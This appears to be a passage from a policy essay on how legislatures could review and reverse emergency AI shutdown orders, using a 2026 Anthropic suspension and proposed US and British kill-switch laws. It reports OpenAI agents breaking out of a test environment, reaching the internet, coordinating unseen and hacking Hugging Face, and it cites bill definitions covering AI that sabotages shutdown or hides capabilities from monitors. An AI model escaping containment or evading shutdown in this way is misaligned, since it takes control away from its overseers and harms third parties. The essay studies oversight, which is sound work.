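Only the seven-day limit would force the government to ask for a vote. Without a vote, Fable 5 would have come back on 19 June, a week before Lutnick allowed the limited return of Mythos 5. Anthropic's customers would have avoided 11 pointless days without the model if the jailbreak was as minor as the company claimed. But if it was as dangerous as Lutnick feared, foreign intelligence services would have had 11 more days to use it, and he would have lost much of his leverage to demand a better filter.

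Whether a seven-day limit is fair to the government depends on how fast the legislature can approve a justified order. Pennsylvania's General Assembly took 18 days to extend the motorway emergency and the full 21 to extend the hurricane emergency, though no one voted against either extension. Legislatures tend to work to their deadlines, so it might have moved faster with less time. It ended the COVID emergency in two days when its leaders wanted to. Under Roy's bill, however, a committee could hold the approval resolution for ten days, by which time a seven-day order would have lapsed.

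Neither the 21-day limit nor the 30-day limit would have directly affected Lutnick's order, but either might have changed the negotiations. His letter set no end date, so Anthropic could not know when to expect its models back. When he sent his second letter on 26 June, a 21-day order would have had a week left and a 30-day order 16 days. A company that expects an order to expire in a week has less reason to accept new conditions, unless it thinks the legislature will approve an extension or officials will find another power to use.

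A 21-day limit therefore looks better than a 30-day one for AI orders, and Pennsylvania has shown that a legislature can meet it when members agree. But a legislature that wanted a vote on an order as short as Lutnick's would need a limit closer to seven days and a much faster procedure than Roy's bill provides.

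## Whether a vote can come in time, and what it can still undo

A faster procedure helps only if voting is the slow part. Before a vote can end an emergency order, legislators have to learn that the order exists, meet, and understand the evidence behind it. After the vote, the executive has to comply or lose a fight over a veto, and the company has to switch its system back on. The table gives the timing of these stages in four cases, counted from when the executive acted.

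| Stage | Seoul, martial law, 2024 | Ottawa, convoy emergency, 2022 | Washington, border wall, 2019 | Washington, Anthropic order, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn of the order | At once, on television | Same day | Same day | From the company; text of the letter after 4 days |
| Meet | 2 h 21 min | 3 days | 7 days until a member introduced a resolution | No sitting on the order |
| Understand the evidence | No inquiry needed | Written reasons after 2 days | Congress had already debated the wall | Senators still asking after 52 days |
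| Vote | 2 h 35 min | Commons after 7 days, Senate never | Both chambers after 27 days | None |
| Get past the executive | Cabinet complied after 6 h 3 min | Government gave up the powers after 9 days | Veto after 28 days, failed override after 39 | Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days |
| Restore what the order stopped | Troops began leaving after 2 h 44 min | 9 days | Never, as the emergency continued | 19 days |

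The border-wall resolution waited 15 days in a Senate committee, and the president then vetoed it. A better statute could have removed both obstacles. Congress never reached that stage with the Anthropic order, because members could not find out enough to decide whether they opposed it. A binding vote the day after Lutnick sent his letter would have come three days before the letter's text became public.

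### The Hugging Face intrusion

A second AI emergency followed a month later, in July 2026. The government issued no order, but the dates show how soon anyone could have judged one. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack with their safeguards reduced. The models ran as agents, which can take actions on their own, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. While trying to solve the test problems, they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

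| Date, 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents get round the controls again and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network |
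| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Only the vote in Seoul was faster. But a legislature does not have to act faster than an attack, because the executive responds to the attack and the legislature responds to the executive's order. The legislature's deadline depends on how long the order lasts and how much harm it does in the meantime.

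In July it was harder to tell which company's model to shut down. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had removed the attacker from its systems but still did not know which model had driven the attack. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards broken or one that anybody could download. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI admitted that its own models were behind the attack five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also reported. An official who wanted to suspend the responsible model on 16 July would have had to guess which company to write to, and a legislature voting on the order two days later could not have corrected the guess.

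Members of Congress waited much longer for the details. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked the company for a briefing in a letter published on 31 July (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez request briefing from OpenAI following serious AI security incident*, 2026). On 10 August, 29 members led by Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui demanded the logs of the incident (Becker's Hospital Review, *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*). A month after the attack, they still had to ask when the agent had reached the internet and when OpenAI had stopped it, according to the text on the website of Casar's office (2026).

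OpenAI's 37-page report appeared 46 days after the first break-in. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI replied to the members on 31 August. Casar called the reply "insufficient" in a second letter (Congressman Casar's office, 2026) and complained that the company still had not released the logs.

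### Secrecy and expertise

An AI order can be hard to judge for two reasons, which Rozenshtein describes with the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box". The inner box is the AI system, because even its designers cannot fully explain why it produced a particular result. The outer box is national security classification, which lets the executive decide what legislators see. Suppose officials suspend a model because they have intelligence that a foreign service plans to misuse it. To judge the order, members need to know both whether the intelligence is good, which depends on classified information, and whether the model would give that service anything it lacks, which is a technical question.

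A confidential order delays even the first request for evidence, and in June the delay would have been longer if Anthropic had kept quiet.

Congress could not have solved the July problem by declassifying documents, because OpenAI held the logs. A law that makes only the executive hand over its evidence would not cover records like these. In many AI emergencies the developer will know more than the government does, so the legislature also needs a right to the developer's records, with protection for trade secrets and for details that would help an attacker.

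Members would also need people who can understand those records. Rozenshtein argues that congressional staff lack the technical expertise to evaluate AI systems. He suggests restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on science and technology, and creating an independent inspector general for AI whose experts have security clearances. He concedes that agencies tend to capture the inspectors who watch them, and that even a Congress that understood AI might defer to the President. To help, either office would have to exist before the emergency began.

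AI tools may make up for some of the missing staff. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and reported doing in hours what would usually take days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. Legislative staff could prepare a similar system in advance, but they would have to check its conclusions carefully, especially if the tool came from the company under the order or from a competitor.

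### Briefings, recalls and remote votes

Secure briefings would have saved the most time in both cases. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new models' hacking abilities, one of the first such briefings, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Regular briefings like this would let staff learn the basics before an emergency, so they could spend the first days of a dispute on the order itself.

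But people who give briefings choose what to include. A company will defend its product and an official will defend the order, so members should hear from both, and from someone who has tested the model and works for neither. METR and Redwood's work in July was a step towards this, but OpenAI commissioned it and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. A statute could let the legislature pick the testers and decide what they examine.

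Members who attend classified briefings also cannot tell their colleagues what changed their minds, so the other members have to trust them when they vote. Trusting a few colleagues from both parties seems better than trusting either the company or the government based on who tells the more convincing story, but it is a weak basis for ending an order that might be protecting people.

Recall rules matter only when the legislature is away. That would be a problem in Washington in October 2026, because the House recess runs through the midterm elections. A five-day recall rule like Britain's would solve it, but Roy's bill leaves the decision to party leaders. The simplest design would recall members automatically as soon as the executive issued an emergency order.

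Remote voting would spare members the journey, and in Seoul it might have let them vote from outside the fence. But members cannot read classified evidence at home, so remote voting works better when the evidence is public. It also depends on networks that an AI-run attack might disable, and a government would be most likely to issue a drastic order during such an attack. Even if the vote went ahead, the losing side could claim that someone had tampered with it. In June 2026 remote voting would have made little difference, because distance was not what kept members from reaching a view.

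With all these arrangements in place, a legislature might get a copy of the order on the first day and the evidence by the third, and vote by the seventh. OpenAI had come forward by 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, so members voting then would at least have known whose models were responsible.

### What lifting an order can bring back

The legislature has more time to vote if it can undo the measure later. Governments can restrict an AI system at several levels. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would create a framework ranging from an "initial slow down to a full shutdown", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Congressman Lieu's office, 2026).

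Throttling is the mildest level. The company limits how many requests the model answers, how fast it works or which tasks it will do. Engineers can usually remove such a limit quickly, and users lose only the work they could not do in the meantime. A legislature could let throttling run for weeks before voting without doing much lasting harm.

Suspending a model takes it out of service but leaves everything needed to run it. Restoring service is technically easy, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the order ended. Customers may not come back as quickly. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators warned that sudden interruptions could push companies and governments towards Chinese models. They noted that the share price of a Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence of lasting damage, because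 share prices rise for many reasons and the senators were arguing against the government's process. But the worry is reasonable, since a hospital that moves its software to another supplier in the second week of a suspension may not switch back if the suspension ends in the third.

Seizing the computers is harder to reverse. The government can return them, but technicians then have to reinstall and test them, and the chips will have lost value as newer ones were released. A data centre often serves many customers, so a seizure aimed at one model could interrupt unrelated services. The legislature would have good reason to vote before the government moved any hardware, perhaps after officials had cut the computers' power or network connection.

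Deleting a model's weights is permanent unless someone has kept a copy. The developer could train a replacement at great expense, but it would not behave exactly like the original. Deletion also destroys the evidence testers would need to check whether the model was as dangerous as officials claimed. If a thief already has a copy, deleting the original does not remove the danger.

OpenAI kept the weights of the research model that drove the July attack, but said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model (OpenAI, 2026). The company reported that the model family was shut down by 23 July, then found another saved version and shut that down on 29 July. If a developer can overlook a version of its own model for several days, outside officials should expect to miss some too.

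A statute could let the executive order a model locked in storage but require a vote for anything more drastic, such as deleting it. The weights would be encrypted on machines that don't run them, and the company and a court might each hold part of the key. Officials may reply that a sufficiently dangerous model should not exist at all. The July agents broke out of an environment meant to hold them, but they were running at the time. Encrypted weights on a disk can't act, so the remaining risk is that a person steals them or obtains the key.

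Some measures leave nothing for a vote to reverse. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI system that detects a foreign probe of the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables the attacker's military networks three minutes later. The President hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from the news. Congress can control such an operation only by setting rules beforehand on what the system may do without human approval.

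### A vote that restarts a dangerous system

Legislators can also be wrong to end an order. OpenAI made a comparable mistake when it restarted tests too soon. Its responders found the compromised server on 5 July, spent two days fixing what they understood to be the problem, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI had its own engineers and direct access to the logs, but its incident leaders had not realized that the agents were communicating with each other. A legislature deciding whether to let a system restart would usually know less than OpenAI did.

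The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe any real model. A government has suspended a model, which costs the model's users $20 million a day. In 20 days the company will finish a filter that makes the model safe, and the dispute will no longer matter. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous now. If it is, restoring it before the filter is ready will cause $10 billion of damage.

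Ending the order immediately would cost $1 billion on average, because there is a 10% chance of a $10 billion loss. Keeping it for all 20 days would cost $400 million. The legislature should therefore keep the order, even though the model is nine times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. Ending it at once would make sense only if the chance of danger were below 4%, the point at which the two costs are equal.

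Now suppose that independent testers can find out in five days whether the model is dangerous. Waiting for them costs $100 million. If the model is harmless, the legislature ends the order on day 5. If it is dangerous, the suspension continues for another 15 days and costs another $300 million. The average cost is $100 million plus 10% of $300 million, or $130 million, which is about a third of the cost of keeping the order for the full 20 days. The saving comes entirely from the test, since a faster vote without it would have saved nothing.

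Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test always clears harmless models but also clears one in five dangerous ones. The average cost, in millions of dollars, is then 100 + 10% × (80% × 300 + 20% × 10,000), or 324. If the test clears three in ten dangerous models, the average cost rises to 421, and the legislature would do better to ignore the test and keep the order. Before relying on a reassuring result, members should ask how often the same test has cleared a model that later proved dangerous.

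With the same numbers, locking the weights away costs less than deleting them. Suppose replacing the model would cost $3 billion, including the service users lose while they wait. Locking the weights away for 20 days costs $400 million. Even if a thief were certain to steal the locked copy, the theft would add only $1 billion on average, for a total of $1.4 billion.

One objection is that officials can justify any order by imagining a big enough disaster. If the possible damage were $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the legislature would be justified in ending the suspension at once only if it thought the chance of danger was below 0.4%, and a risk of theft above 26% would justify deletion. The arithmetic cannot prevent such exaggeration, but members can ask officials for the evidence behind both the probability and the damage, and give little weight to any figure that lacks it.

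### Posner and Vermeule's doubt

A quick procedure and good evidence are worth little if legislators will not stand up to the executive in an emergency. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think they mostly won't. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argued that public opinion and elections restrain a modern president, while Congress, the courts and the law do very little. They argued that this is especially true in a crisis, because the public demands fast action and legislators know how little they understand, so they rationally "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best" (quoted in Posner 2020, *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*).

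The first week of the Anthropic order fits Posner and Vermeule's theory well. Senator Rounds withheld judgment because nobody had briefed him, as a rational legislator would under their theory. They also thought executive dominance was desirable on the whole, though Posner admitted in 2020 that this optimism was harder to sustain under President Trump.

Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, challenges Posner and Vermeule's theory with an example from the financial crisis. In September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and begged for legislation. The theory does not make clear why he needed to beg, since he knew far more than Congress did about a technical emergency. Huq also points to the spending restrictions Congress used to stop President Obama from emptying the Guantánamo Bay prison. He argues that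 law and politics restrain presidents together, and that neither restrains them much alone.

Both of Huq's examples depend on money. Paulson needed new funds, and Congress stopped Obama by refusing to pay for transfers. Ordering a company to switch off a model takes almost no money, and it takes no new law if a statute already gives the government the power. Huq sees some merit in the view that Congress is better at blocking new initiatives than at controlling powers the President already has. An AI shutdown would usually rely on existing powers.

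The pandemic gives broader evidence against Posner and Vermeule. In *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg collected data on government responses around the world and found that courts in many countries reviewed emergency measures, while legislatures supervised governments and sometimes passed new laws. But they point out that information and the ability to respond are widely dispersed in a pandemic. Local officials and hospitals could see whether a restriction made sense. In an AI emergency, one developer and a few officials may hold nearly all the evidence, which is closer to the situation Posner and Vermeule describe.

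American state legislatures eventually restrained their governors. According to Reason, at least 47 states considered limits on governors' emergency powers between 2020 and 2022, and more than two dozen adopted some. Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026) calls the result a "shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection". If Schwab is right, legislatures that had too little say during the emergency then weakened the response to the next one.

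Another reply to Posner and Vermeule is that, although Congress seldom reverses anything, a president who expects a damaging fight there may decide not to act. The best experimental evidence comes from Christenson and Kriner (2017), in *Mobilizing the Public Against the President*. They told everyone in a survey that Obama had ordered limits on carbon emissions. One group heard nothing more. A second group heard that many Democrats in Congress objected that the order would raise energy prices, eliminate jobs and bypass the legislature, and a third heard the same objections attributed to Republicans. Support for the order was lower than in the first group, by about the same amount, in both groups that heard criticism. Criticism also reduced support for airstrikes against the Islamic State and for a cap on student loan payments.

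These experiments measured how the public reacts, which presidents might not care about. *Congressional Pushback in the Public Sphere*, a 2020 book chapter based on similar experiments, argues that presidents who foresee a backlash "may rationally forgo acting unilaterally". Such restraint is hard to prove because it leaves no order to study. Earlier work by Christenson and Kriner (2016) found that Americans care much more about party and policy than about whether a president acts alone. Critics of an AI shutdown would probably persuade more people by complaining about the lost service than about the separation of powers.

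There is some indirect evidence that presidents avoid orders the public will dislike. If they do, most of the orders they issue should be popular, and Kriner (2026), in *Not with a Bang but a Whimper*, finds that this was true of George W. Bush, Obama and Biden. The median Biden action had 65% approval. This pattern is consistent with caution, though the three presidents may simply have wanted to do popular things. Trump is the exception, with less than 40% support for the median action of his second term. Kriner argues that he acts to please his core supporters.

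Republicans in Congress had little incentive to resist Trump, who had won all but three of their House districts in 2024. Senators Mike Lee and Jerry Moran had both introduced a bill under Biden to require congressional approval for new trade barriers, but both voted against ending Trump's tariff emergency.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Posner and Vermeule accept that Congress can hurt a president by turning the public against him, which is what the experiments tested. They would also expect an approval vote in the first week of an AI emergency to pass, because members would know least and the public would be most afraid. A second vote a few weeks later would better test whether legislators were willing to say no, but an order as short as Lutnick's would already have ended.

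## Reversal rights in the AI shutdown proposals of 2026

Commerce Secretary Lutnick stopped Fable 5 using an export law that was not written for AI shutdowns. During 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed powers specifically for such shutdowns. Their drafts set out companies' duties and the penalties for disobeying, but none would give the legislature a vote on whether a shutdown should continue.

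### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running an AI system, cut off its users or shut it down entirely. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred.

Four kinds of event would count. The first three are an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding what it can do from a monitoring mechanism, or behaving in a way its developer did not intend and causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The fourth, a "loss-of-control scenario", covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. This is very broad, and a chatbot that kept offering refunds against its operator's instructions might qualify,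 although any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

The bill would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. A company that only gave its model away as a free download would probably not be covered.

Neither of the summer's two emergencies clearly falls under the bill. Lutnick's order would have had no basis in it, because Fable 5 had done what Amazon's researchers asked and nobody had reported any damage. The Hugging Face intrusion is more arguable. Covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped. The Secretary could argue that the test ended once they reached the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment.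 But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence. Lieu's text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so he could not have drafted it with that case in mind.

After an order, the Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to include the evidence. The order would have no end date. To reverse it, Congress would have to pass an ordinary bill and probably override a veto, as with Lutnick's order.

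The company would get firmer deadlines than Congress. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If no answer came, the request would fail. The company would therefore know the outcome within a week, when Congress might still be waiting for its report. In the meantime, it would have to obey the order or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the court could take months to rule.

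Members of Congress would probably hear about the order quickly anyway, because the company would have to notify users and operators as soon as practicable. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. The bill doesn't provide for a later vote in Congress, but these duties would make one more useful, since members could examine the records and the company could put the model back into service.

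### New clause 12

The main British proposal began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled new clause 12 with the support of 11 others, including Conservatives and a Plaid Cymru member. The clause, published in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system that it runs. Ministers would have had to make those regulations before the powers existed.

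Before using the power, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the computer systems behind important services had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" covers large-scale disruption of infrastructure, severe harm to human life and serious damage to national security.

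This test is narrower than some of the clause's supporters suggested. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules and backed the amendment. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, he said the amendment would help if somebody was using British data centres for cyberattacks, or if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The first case meets the test but the second does not, because the clause covers only systems already available to many people or to essential services, and only after a compromise has occurred.

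The Secretary of State would have had seven days to send Parliament a report on the shutdown and the reasons for it, and would have had to take "all reasonable steps" to arrange a debate in each House. The Civil Contingencies Act allows seven days for an approval vote, but here ministers could have spent that time writing a report, and the shutdown would have continued whatever members said in the debate. The data centre could not have reopened until it had completed a review and taken steps to prevent a repeat, under rules that ministers would write.

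MPs considered the clause on 16 June 2026, along with nearly 20 others, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Anthropic order, issued four days earlier, had just cut off British users from Fable 5, and Parliament had no power to reverse it. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the order as proof that a foreign government's decision could derail Britain's digital plans.

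The clause evidently did not get into the bill, though it is unclear whether MPs voted on it. By 21 August, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron had tabled nearly the same text in the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Their version also covered companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale and set a maximum sentence of two years in prison for failing to prepare for a shutdown. It gave Parliament the same role as the earlier clause did.

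The new version weakened an operator's route to court, apparently by accident. Sobel's text let an operator ask the High Court for relief when officials used their enforcement powers, such as closing premises or switching systems off. The Lords text added a subsection on penalties, which moved those powers from subsection (6) to subsection (7), but the provisions on court relief still cite the old numbers. Read literally, they now apply to the wrong subsections. The error is easy to fix, and a judge might well read the clause as intended, but an emergency would be a bad time to argue about it.

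### The government's reply

In the Lords on 1 September, Clement-Jones called the power a "democratically accountable means" of stopping a runaway system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. A minister who used it would have had to explain the decision to Parliament. But Parliament could have ended the shutdown only by passing a new law, and the government normally controls which bills get time in the Commons.

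On 11 September the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026). A government spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The article also reported that officials were still considering narrower measures against the most serious risks.

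A British order could do little about a model running in Virginia, as the government says, but switching off a model that was attacking hospitals from a London data centre would be worthwhile even if American laboratories carried on as before. Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it better to have off switches than not, but advised British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to slow AI development.

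The spokesperson objected that the power would not work, but did not discuss whether Parliament would have enough control over it. A government that later changes its mind about the power will have to answer that question too.

### Directions about suppliers

Ministers were meanwhile asking the Lords for another power that could affect AI companies. The bill already let them give directions to regulated organisations for national security reasons. The government's amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would extend this to "vendor-related directions". A minister could tell an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using a named supplier's products, wherever in the world the supplier is, if those products might threaten national security.

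Such a direction could make an AI model unavailable to British hospitals, banks or power companies, though it would not switch the model off. This partly avoids the government's objection to a kill switch, because a minister can control what a British hospital uses even if the model runs abroad.

Secrecy would be a greater problem than under new clause 12. The minister could withhold the reasons for a direction on national security grounds and forbid the organisation to reveal that it had received one. The minister would normally have to publish a notice, but could leave out anything that might harm national security. Parliament would get an annual report giving the number of directions and the kinds of services affected.

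Ministers would first make regulations naming the organisations they could direct. Parliament would sometimes vote on these regulations, but not on the direction itself. In an urgent case, the regulations would follow the same 28-day made-affirmative procedure as many of the pandemic regulations.

Even a lapse might change little, because it would not affect "the validity of anything previously done under the regulations". Suppose a minister makes urgent regulations and tells a hospital group the next day to stop using a model. Three weeks later, the Lords votes the regulations down. The regulations lapse, but the direction apparently stands. Ministers could also make new regulations the day after the vote.

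Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, which counts 64 government amendments to the bill, concludes that the changes strengthen the executive more than they strengthen scrutiny of it. That judgement seems fair for these directions.

### Where the British bill stands

After the summer's incidents, the government announced on 12 October that it would consider strengthening the bill against AI risks and look at ways to identify near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help officials find out how AI-related security incidents happen, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

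By late November the bill was back in the Commons with a new clause on AI agents. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, explains in the opinion article *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control". Miller mentions no shutdown power. Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. It is unclear whether the bill has since become law.

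A power to gather information could still help a legislature judge a shutdown, since members of Congress spent weeks asking OpenAI for records of the July attack. But the power would help Parliament only if ministers passed on what they learned.

Sobel also planned a separate AI Security Bill, which the BBC said would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI". A permanent ban would let Parliament decide whether to allow that development before an emergency, instead of reacting to a minister's order. The government would still need emergency powers, because existing AI systems can cause serious harm.

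### The proposals compared

The table compares the American bill, the last-resort clause and the government's supplier directions on the five parts of a reversal right. Both Houses' versions of the last-resort clause gave Parliament the same role.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Last-resort clause | Supplier directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts the time limit | Nothing, as the order has no limit | The shutdown starts a seven-day limit for the report only | Making urgent regulations starts a 28-day limit, but directions have none |
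| Who must be told | Congress, with no deadline, and users as soon as practicable | Parliament within seven days | The public, with exceptions, and Parliament once a year in summary |
| Who may force a vote | Nobody | Nobody, though ministers must try to arrange a debate | Nobody, for a direction |
| Majority needed to reverse it | Both chambers, and two-thirds of each after a veto | A majority for a new Act | A majority for a new Act, though either House can reject urgent regulations |
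| If nobody votes | The order continues | The shutdown continues | The direction continues, even if urgent regulations lapse |

As the last row shows, each of the three proposals follows a termination rule, but none contains a special procedure for termination. Opponents of a US national emergency at least have a right to seek a vote, though that right proved weak in the tariff dispute.

### Speed and misuse

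Supporters of a shutdown power argue that officials cannot wait for Parliament or Congress during an attack. Clement-Jones said the British government lacks a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. The July intrusion supports his concern about delay, because OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. Officials could easily have spent that long searching for a suitable statute.

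But officials have to find an attack before they can stop it. Critics quoted by Arab48 pointed out that some attacks by AI agents came to light only months later, when the break-ins were largely over. A shutdown could still prevent the next attack, but a few days' delay to consult the legislature would then matter much less.

Other critics worry about who controls the switch. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, called the Lords proposal a necessary safeguard but said it solved only half the problem, because British dependence on foreign technology already gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over important services. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported his comments and a Proton survey in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Civo and Proton benefit from this fear because they sell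 alternatives to the big American providers, but the Anthropic order showed that the fear was reasonable.

A government could also misuse the power against a domestic company. Lutnick, for example, used his order to obtain commitments from Anthropic that no statute required. The Kill Switch Act would make this harder by requiring an incident. But the Secretary decides whether one has occurred, and "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe much ordinary misbehaviour by AI systems. Because an order under the Act has no end date, the company would have a strong reason to accept whatever the Secretary asked for in return for lifting it.

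The need for speed justifies letting an order take effect immediately, but not letting it last indefinitely. A minister who has 13 hours to stop an attack should not need permission first, but by the second week there has been time to assemble evidence and hold a vote. A fair objection is that the legislature might get the vote wrong or not hold it at all, and any law that sets an expiry date for orders needs to address this.

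### A clause that ends in a vote

The following clause illustrates how Congress could combine a fast order with a real vote. No legislator has proposed it, and its numbers are open to argument.

1. If an AI system is causing serious harm or is about to, the Secretary may order its operator to limit its use, suspend it, or disconnect the computers it runs on. The Secretary must choose the mildest measure likely to work.
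2. The operator must keep an encrypted copy of the system's weights, and its records. No order may require anyone to delete them.
3. An order ends after 24 hours unless the Secretary has sent a copy to both chambers of Congress by then. The Secretary and the operator must send both chambers their evidence within three days.
4. An order to limit use ends after 21 days. Any other order ends after seven days.
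5. Only a joint resolution may extend an order, by up to 30 days at a time. Any member may introduce one, in fixed wording that nobody may amend. The House must vote at least two days before the order would end, and the Senate at least one day before. Neither may debate for more than four hours.
6. Without a joint resolution, officials may not use this or any other law to suspend or disconnect the same system, or a close successor, for more than seven days in any 90. They may not limit its use for more than 21 days in any 90.
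7. If either chamber is away when the Secretary suspends or disconnects a system, it must meet by the fourth day.

Subsection 3 discourages secrecy, because an order would lapse the next day if the Secretary ignored the duty to notify Congress, as President Yoon ignored his duty to notify the National Assembly.

The fixed wording in subsection 5 prevents the problem that arose over the Canada tariffs, when both chambers voted against the emergency but passed different texts. It also stops opponents from attaching an unrelated amendment. But it means that Congress could not approve a suspension on the condition that, for example, hospitals kept access to the model. The Secretary would have to write such exceptions into the order.

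Subsection 6 addresses evasion by reissuing the same order or switching to another statute. It would have applied to Lutnick's letter, even though he relied on export controls, if a court accepted that a licence requirement covering every foreigner amounted to a suspension. The phrase "close successor" would also cause disputes. A lightly retrained version of a model should count, but a new model that shares some of the same training data probably should not.

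### Testing it against Chadha

If the Secretary suspends a model on day 0 and the House rejects an extension on day 5, the House's vote cannot end the order under *Chadha*. The suspension continues until day 7, the end date already set by statute, so the company loses two more days than it would under a one-chamber veto. If both chambers approve the extension, the President will presumably sign it at once. The clause follows the safest version of an approval rule.

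Under subsection 3, an order survives if the Secretary has sent a copy to Congress, even if Congress has not received it. If survival depended on receipt, a congressional clerk could end an order by refusing delivery, and a court might treat that refusal as a legislative veto by a single employee.

Either chamber could still set aside its voting deadline, as the House did over the Canada tariffs. As under Roy's bill, the President's allies would have no reason to do so. Leaders who opposed the order might try, but they would normally need a majority, so a majority that wanted the suspension could stop them.

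### Testing it against a recess

If the Secretary had suspended a model on Friday 16 October 2026, during the House's recess for the midterm elections, Congress would have received a copy of the order by Saturday and the evidence by Monday. Both chambers would have had to meet by Tuesday. The House would have voted by Wednesday and the Senate by Thursday. Without an extension, the order would have ended on Friday 23 October, 11 days before the election.

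Many members would have been campaigning in close races, and some would have stayed away. If too few had come to vote, the order would have lapsed, and absent members would have had to explain to voters why a possibly dangerous model was back in service, which gave them a strong reason to attend. But a chamber could also have voted before the recess to set the recall rule aside. The clause cannot prevent this, although members would be taking a political risk if an emergency followed.

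An AI-run attack that grounded flights and disrupted communications could stop Congress from meeting, and the clause would then end the suspension during the attack that had made it necessary. Roy's ARTICLE ONE bill starts the time limit only when Congress can meet. The same rule for a shutdown would reward an executive who kept members out, as Yoon tried to do. The leaders of the two chambers could not extend the order themselves, because under *Chadha* that would be lawmaking without a vote.

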